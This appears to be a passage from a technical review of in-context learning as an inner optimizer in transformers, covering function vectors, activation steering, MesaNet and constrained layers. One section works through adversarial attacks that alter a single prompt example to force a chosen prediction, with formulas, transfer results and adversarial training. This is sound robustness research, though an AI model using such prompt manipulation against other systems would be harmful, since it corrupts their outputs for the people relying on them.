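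Function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) searched for these heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by averaging each head's output over correct prompts for a task and inserting the average into prompts with shuffled answers. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

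They compared both kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by each score did not overlap. Heads that scored highly on one measure still tended to score well on the other, so they tested the two groups separately. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

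Disabling function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads intact did about as little damage as disabling random heads. On the older measure, which compares loss at the 500th token with loss at the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement with the 2022 work. Some function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training, but no function-vector heads became induction heads.

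This is the best causal evidence from language models for any of the explanations, but it does not show how the heads compute the vector. If a regression network stored its fitted weights in one place, they would also count as a function vector, because they represent the task and could be transferred to another prompt. For familiar tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the vector more plausibly selects something the model has already learned.

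### When the task changes mid-prompt

Switching tasks partway through a prompt shows how strongly earlier examples influence later answers. To test this, Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on regression with linear and quadratic functions of two variables, and never switched tasks within a training prompt. At test time, they gave the network up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and then a quadratic query.

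Without linear examples, the error was close to zero once the network had seen more than two quadratic ones. Linear examples raised the error. Additional quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less than the last. The outcome also depended on how outer training had combined the two tasks:

- Networks trained on linear functions first and only quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest.
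- Networks trained on linear functions first and then on both kinds came next.
- Networks trained on both kinds throughout recovered least.

The fastest networks did much worse when the switch was from quadratic to linear functions. They had partly forgotten the linear ones, which may be why linear examples misled them less.

An inner optimizer could produce this kind of interference. Suppose a network fits all the examples by least squares, using both the inputs and their squares as features. In long prompts with equal numbers of linear and quadratic examples, the fitted coefficients of each function are on average half their true values. With three times as many quadratic examples as linear ones, the quadratic coefficients are three quarters of their true values and the linear ones a quarter. The error would then rise with more linear examples and fall more and more slowly with more quadratic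 ones, as it did in the experiment. But fixed least squares would not depend on the order of training, so at least some of these networks did something else. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with explicit regression methods to future work.

The evidence on interference in language models is less controlled. Rød and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent with one story in the prompt to about 75 percent with eight. The model may have confused the stories, so the result is weak evidence about whether it was fitting anything.

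### Interventions on recent models

More recent studies edit a model's activations to find out which information it uses. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in Llama 3 and in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It transfers relationships between concepts from one prompt to another and compares the effect with that of random edits. Such tests examine what a model represents, not the rule it uses to update those representations.

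*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) shows that a probe can mislead. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe identified the task in the prompt with 100 percent accuracy, but replacing the activations at one position with those from a different task never made the model switch tasks, whichever of its 28 layers was edited. Replacing the activations at all the example answers at once, in layer 8, made it switch in 96 percent of cases. Three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters gave similar results. The edits worked only between tasks with compatible answer formats, which suggests that the model was following a template for its output. A gradient step would also combine information from all the examples, so the need to edit several positions is not in itself evidence against one.

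The most direct test of error-driven learning uses grammar. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and which form is more common depends on the verb. After reading one form, people and language models become more likely to use it. The effect is larger when the form is unusual for the verb, as expected if they learn from prediction errors. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, 2026) looked for a prediction-error signal in three Llama models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

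The researchers recorded the model's activation at the verb in prompts that repeated one form, averaged it over ten prompts, and added the average to the model's activations on new sentences without examples. From layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model onwards, this shifted the model towards the repeated form for all 22 verbs. They then found a direction in these averaged vectors that encodes a verb's preference and edited the vectors along it. Reversing the encoded preference also reversed its effect on the output, so the model uses this information.

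The vectors contained an error signal, which is information about how unexpected a form was for its verb. Editing this signal had effects like those of a gradient update, but the unedited vectors did not reproduce the larger effect of unusual forms. Vectors from verbs that favour the "to" form pushed the model further towards that form, whereas error-driven learning predicts the opposite. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the error signal in these vectors when it produces text. Since each vector comes from a single position, the model could still compute an error-driven update from activations elsewhere in the prompt.

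## Steering the inner optimizer

An inner optimizer's answer depends on its data, its starting point, its steps and its objective. Someone who wants to change the answer can intervene at several places, from the prompt to the network's design. The table shows what each intervention alters and whether researchers have tried it on a network whose inner optimizer they had identified.

| Intervention | Alters | Identified optimizer? |
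|---|---|---|
| Changing an example in the prompt | Data | Yes, in a single linear attention layer |
| Adding learned tokens to the prompt | Data, perhaps the starting point | Partly, in small sequence predictors |
| Adding a vector to the activations | Data in linear attention networks, unknown in language models | Only in linear attention networks |
| Building a solver into a layer | Steps and objective of that layer | Yes, by design |
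| Training every layer to lower the loss | Steps, indirectly | No |

### One altered example

After one gradient step from zero weights, the prediction for a query x is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so each label's effect grows in proportion to its size, without limit. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 3. Raising the second label by 10 adds 0.1 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 6 and moves the prediction to 9. An attacker who wanted the layer to predict −3 could solve the same formula for the second label and lower it from 4 to −6.

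Taking more steps does not help. Least squares predicts 6 on the original points and 18 on the points (1, 2) and (2, 14), so the altered label now moves the answer by 12. This happens because squared error gives points with larger residuals more influence on the fit. If the prompt also contains a third, correct point (3, 6), least squares gives a weight of 3.43 instead of 2. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors would give exactly 2.

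*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single linear attention layer trained by gradient flow on noiseless regression has this weakness at every point in training. An attacker can make the layer produce any chosen answer by replacing one example. The attacker can draw the input from the usual distribution and choose the label, or keep any nonzero label and choose the input.

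Changing an example's input is less conspicuous than changing its label. In the paper's setting of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the best single step multiplies each yᵢ(xᵢ·x) by 1/61. Labels and dot products both have a typical size of about 4.5, so moving the prediction by 4.5 through a label requires changing that label by about 61, or 14 times its typical size. Changing the input can have the same effect with an ordinary label if the new input points in the query's direction and is about three times as long as usual.

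Anwar and colleagues applied their formulas to linear attention layers trained in the ordinary way, and the layers gave almost exactly the intended answers. This is the clearest case of steering an identified inner optimizer, because the theory of the algorithm was enough to calculate the change to the prompt.

The team had no such formula for standard GPT-2-type transformers, so they searched for harmful examples by gradient descent. In eight-layer networks, altering one input usually brought the prediction close to the target, while attacks on labels generally had to alter several. Attacks on a linear attention layer never need to alter more than one example. The difference may be explained by the saturation that Naim and colleagues observed, where predictions grow much less than the labels. Deeper networks were not consistently more robust. Longer prompts helped against a fixed number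 of altered examples, but not against a fixed proportion of them.

### What adversarial training changed

Anwar and colleagues then trained transformers on attacked prompts. For each prompt, they took five gradient steps to find a harmful change, then trained the network to give the correct answer despite it. They did this either for 500,000 steps from the start or for 100,000 steps after ordinary training. Both made the networks much more robust, and the shorter training worked about as well as the longer.

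Networks trained against attacks that altered three examples also resisted attacks that altered seven much better than ordinary networks did. Training against altered inputs hardly reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately.

It is unclear whether this training changed the inner objective. A network that resists arbitrarily large label changes cannot be running gradient descent on the squared error or exact least squares. It might instead discard outliers or reduce a loss that grows more slowly than the squared error. Researchers could test for this by raising one label in stages, much like the edits to residuals described earlier, and checking whether the predictions level off, though output saturation could also cause that.

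Researchers can also use altered prompts to compare algorithms, since two networks that run the same algorithm with the same settings should respond the same way. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers trained from different random starts, but poorly between larger networks. Attacks calculated for one step of gradient descent raised the error of standard transformers but did not produce the attacker's chosen answer, and attacks designed for transformers often affected least squares differently.

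These results suggest that neither one gradient step nor exact least squares fully describes the standard transformers. They are weaker evidence that the larger networks run different algorithms from one another. Altered prompts lie outside the training distribution, where two networks running the same algorithm could behave differently because outer training stored different settings in them.

### Learned tokens in the prompt

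Changing the prompt can also repair an inner optimizer's training set. In a regression prompt, the sequence predictors described earlier also join each output to the next, unrelated input. Von Oswald and colleagues inserted a separator token after every example and tuned only the vector for that token on regression tasks, which reduced the error considerably. They then tuned a second token, placed once at the start of the prompt, and this further improved predictions after the first few examples.

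The separator changes the optimizer's data, but keeping each output apart from the next input would not be enough to recover the true matrix. Suppose the separator were a vector of zeros and the network fitted all neighbouring pairs by least squares. Each output would still count as an input, but with a target of zero instead of a random one. For the tasks in this experiment, the fitted matrix would then still approach half the true one as examples accumulate. To remove this shrinkage, the separator would have to make the network ignore the pairs with zero targets or give them less weight. The softmax in the first layer could do that, but the experiment does not show whether it does.

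The token at the start may work differently, by indicating what kind of prompt follows, which is how von Oswald and colleagues describe its purpose. It may instead change the starting weights. In linear attention, a fixed token has an equivalent effect because it adds the same product of a value and a key to every prompt's matrix. That would fit its effect on early predictions, because a starting point matters less as examples accumulate. However, the true matrices in these tasks were random rotations with an average of zero, so no single starting matrix would be a good guess for all of them.

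### Vectors that act as examples

Activation steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. The function vectors described earlier are one example. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes each one as the sum of the average outputs of a few important attention heads. Todd, Li and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that these vectors work even when added while the model processes ordinary text. Adding the vectors of two tasks also combined the tasks to some extent.

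*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest link between such vectors and a known optimizer. It studies linear attention networks on regression prompts in which each example consists of an input, an empty token in place of an arrow, and an output. The analysis found points with nearly zero gradient at which the layers run GD++. At these points, the first layer also joins inputs to outputs and writes a weighted sum of all the examples into each arrow token. Networks trained for the study developed weights that closely matched this structure.

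If a researcher moves an arrow token's vector to a prompt without examples, the vector acts as a single example. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) add up to (3, 6), which lies on the same line. For a query of 3, the layer from the earlier example would then predict 0.1 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 5.4, close to the correct 6. The vector changes the optimizer's data but not its steps or objective.

This account predicts that vectors taken from language models will fail on some tasks. One gradient step on a single example (x, y) produces a weight matrix proportional to yxᵀ, which turns every query into a multiple of y. Such a matrix cannot swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the two answers point in different directions. Dong and colleagues constructed tasks that no matrix of this kind can solve and found that these vectors failed on them. Inserting several vectors into prompts that already had examples improved performance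 on a range of tasks.

That suggests the vectors act like examples in language models too. But a vector that only selects a familiar task could also fail when the task needs two different mappings, so the failure does not show that the model contains an optimizer.

In small transformers, a vector can also steer the network without affecting the part that learns new tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained networks on sequences from a limited set of tasks. One was a 16-layer network trained on noisy regression in six dimensions. They defined a task's vector as the average activation for that task in long prompts, minus the average over all tasks.

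On familiar tasks, the activations were close to a mixture of these vectors, each weighted by roughly the Bayesian probability of its task. Moving the activations along these vectors changed the predictions accordingly. To solve new tasks, however, the networks used directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors, and these directions appeared only after training on enough tasks. Injecting a task vector would therefore mostly select among memorized tasks.

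Methods for extracting task vectors from language models do not always work well on regression. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) applied one such method to transformers trained from scratch on linear functions and found that the vectors were noisy. It proposes an additional training method to make networks form clearer ones.

*In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (2024) records a vector after each example in a language model's prompt, treats the difference between successive vectors as a gradient, and applies momentum, a technique from numerical optimization, to these differences. The researchers compute the momentum outside the model, so the method is not evidence that the model computes momentum itself.

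### Steering as a change of prior

A steering vector can also come from contrasting sets of prompts. A common method subtracts the average activation on one set from the average on another, such as harmless prompts from harmful ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that adding such a vector changes how likely the model considers a concept before it reads any examples. The examples then add evidence. Their formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of the concept is

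b + am + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting value, m is the strength of the steering vector, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted to the model's behaviour. The power of N allows each additional example to count for less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 1/2. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. A vector of strength 1 reduces this to 9, and the same vector with the opposite sign raises it to 25. The effect of steering can therefore look sudden. With 9 examples, steering with strength 1 would raise the probability from 27 to 50 percent.

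The team tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a given personality, such as a narcissistic one. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five datasets. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which behaviour would switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

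The formula worked only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering usually had a clear effect in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses.

If a language model contained a regression optimizer, changing its prior could mean changing the objective it minimizes. A Gaussian prior centred on w₀, for example, adds a penalty proportional to ‖w − w₀‖², which changes when w₀ moves. But the formula for steering does not show that this happens. It adds the prior and the evidence together, so the steering vector could instead act after the model has combined the examples. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model carries out the inference.

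### Activation shifts and weight changes

Activation steering can also imitate fine-tuning. If a matrix W multiplies an activation h, changing h by Δh changes the result by WΔh, while changing the weights by ΔW changes it by (ΔW)h. For small changes, the two interventions have the same effect on a token if WΔh = (ΔW)h. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out this correspondence for the MLPs in current language models. A shift before the MLP cannot generally reproduce changes to the MLP's last matrix, so they placed the shift after the whole transformer block.

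A fixed vector would not match the effect of a weight change on every token, because that effect, (ΔW)h, depends on the activation h. Adila and colleagues therefore trained small functions that compute the shift from the activation. On average across tasks and models, their method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 percent as many parameters.

Weight changes and activation shifts are not interchangeable. Suppose a block adds a feature max(x, 0) to its input x. Changing the output weights rescales the feature, while a linear shift after the block rescales the sum. Neither change alone can turn the block into the absolute value |x|, but the two together can, by changing the feature's weight from 1 to −2 and multiplying the sum by −1. Training both kinds of change together improved performance by up to 3.8 percent over the better of the two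 alone, provided the researchers prevented the two kinds from learning the same directions.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) starts from the theorem described earlier, that a prompt has the same effect as changing the model's weights differently for each token. It fits one fixed vector and one fixed matrix to these changes over many examples, so that a model can reuse the prompt's approximate effect without the prompt in its input. The best fixed vector is the average of the individual vectors.

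These methods show that researchers can change a language model's output by changing its activations, but none of them identifies an inner optimizer. A change to the activations might replace an optimizer's answer, alter its data or bypass it. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know where the model stores its current fit and how the next layer updates it.

### Building the optimizer into a layer

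Designers can avoid the problem of identification by choosing the optimizer themselves. The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues first used to test their theory of trained transformers, replaces an attention head with a solver for a stated least-squares problem. At each token, it finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σᵢ ζᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ trace(ΦΛΦᵀ)

and outputs Φq. Here kᵢ, vᵢ and q are the usual keys, values and query. The weights ζᵢ let the layer gradually forget old tokens, and the positive diagonal matrix Λ penalizes large entries in Φ.

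The original version updated its solution one token at a time, which made poor use of the hardware that trains language models. At 400 million parameters, it trained about ten times more slowly than the newer version, and its perplexity was about 23 percent worse because it could not be trained with forgetting. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

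von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved both problems by using conjugate gradient, the fast gradient-only method described earlier. The output can be written as G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where G is the weighted sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ and H is the weighted sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ. Conjugate gradient computes (H + Λ)⁻¹q separately for every query, so the layer can process many tokens at once. With zero steps it leaves the query unchanged, and the layer becomes ordinary linear attention with forgetting.

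The team trained language models with up to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 30 conjugate gradient steps in every mesa-layer. They compared these MesaNets with transformers and with recurrent models, which store a fixed-size summary instead of all earlier tokens. One recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, takes a single gradient step on the squared error for each new token. At 1 billion parameters, MesaNet averaged a perplexity of 13.79 on six text collections, compared with 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, and about matched the transformer. The table gives percentage scores on other tests.

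| Test | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that benefits from long context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recall of information in the prompt | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words, with 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

MesaNet's advantage over the transformer was largest early in a text, and the transformer did better on later tokens. MesaNet also had poor recall, which is unsurprising because it compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look them up directly. Solving the inner problem optimally therefore helps, but it does not make up for the information that the summary loses.

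### Adjusting the steps and the penalty

The main drawback of a mesa-layer is the extra computation. With k conjugate gradient steps, it needs roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as linear attention. Training and text generation slowed by much less than a factor of k, because the hardware handled the extra operations efficiently. The additional memory was under 1 percent of the total.

The number of steps the inner optimizer takes can be changed after training. Von Oswald and colleagues found that using fewer steps everywhere made predictions worse, especially late in a text. Letting each head stop once its error fell below a set tolerance worked much better. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the model performed as well as with 30 steps while using about nine on average.

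Conditioning theory explains the difference. In nearly every layer, one or two heads had condition numbers that grew with the length of the text, while those of the other heads stayed low and constant. A fixed number of steps wastes computation on the well-conditioned heads and may leave the problems in the others unfinished.

The penalty Λ also affects how fast the optimizer converges. If the curvatures of H range from 0 to 99, a penalty that adds 1 to each gives κ = 100, and reducing the error by a factor of a million takes up to 73 steps. Adding 10 gives κ = 10.9 and lowers that maximum to 24. But the larger penalty also changes the objective, and therefore the solution. In a direction of curvature 10, the solution keeps 50 percent of the least-squares value instead of 91 percent. Taking fewer steps without changing Λ keeps the same objective but reaches its minimum less accurately.

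In MesaNet, outer training sets Λ for each head, and Λ then stays fixed. A designer could instead set Λ by hand, though the reported experiments do not test how well this would control a trained language model.

### A known loss inside an unknown model

The loss of a mesa-layer does not determine the objective of the whole model. Minimizing the loss trains the layer to map keys to values, but what the keys and values represent depends on outer training. A model trained to write insults and one trained to write thank-you letters could both contain layers that minimize this same loss.

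The rest of the network also determines how the solution is used. If a head correctly predicts 6, the projection after it can turn that into −6, and an MLP's output may not depend on the answer. A MesaNet has many such heads with different inner problems, separated by MLPs that have no stated objective. Although von Oswald and colleagues supplied the optimizer, they note that outer training finds the inner objectives.

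Researchers can read a mesa-layer's data and regularization, calculate the exact minimum and measure how far the solver is from it. In an ordinary transformer, they have to infer all of these. Mesa-layers are therefore useful for studying the calculation within a layer, but they don't guarantee what the model will do with the result.

### Training layers to act like descent steps

Another approach keeps the usual layers and constrains how the loss changes from one to the next. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, required the average loss f after each layer to satisfy

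E[fₗ] ≤ (1 − α) E[fₗ₋₁]

where l numbers the layers and α sets the required improvement. With α = 0.2, the loss after 24 layers could be at most 0.5 percent of its starting value. During training, the method puts a growing penalty on any layer that violates the condition and reduces the penalty when the layer improves. In practice, the conditions hold only approximately.

This kind of training can choose between step schedules that produce the same final output. In the earlier example with steps of sizes 0.45 and 1.26, both orders gave the same final answer, but the first step left 40 percent of the squared error when the smaller step came first and 86 percent when the larger did. A condition with α = 0.2 allows the smaller step first and rules out the reverse order. It would also rule out optimizers that have to raise the loss temporarily to reach a better answer.

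The researchers tested the method by adding noise to the inputs of trained networks. In RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model used here to classify film reviews, the loss normally stayed high until the last few layers. With the constraint, the loss fell more steadily, and accuracy declined less as the noise increased. The benefit was smaller on a test of logical inference. In video denoising, the constrained networks did better under strong noise in five of nine comparisons, about the same in three, and slightly worse in one.

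Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. A GPT-5 judge chose the constrained and ordinary versions equally often on clean inputs, but chose the constrained version 69.9 percent of the time under strong noise. They proved that the conditions hold approximately on shifted data, with an additional error that grows with the size of the shift, so the bound is not very informative for large shifts.

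The drop in loss from layer to layer is not evidence of an inner optimizer. The constraint uses the outer training loss, which compares each layer's prediction with a correct answer that is unavailable when the model is used. It also applies only to the average loss, so the loss on an individual prompt can still rise. A layer could satisfy the constraint by recognizing a few more patterns than the previous one, without fitting a model to the prompt or computing a gradient.
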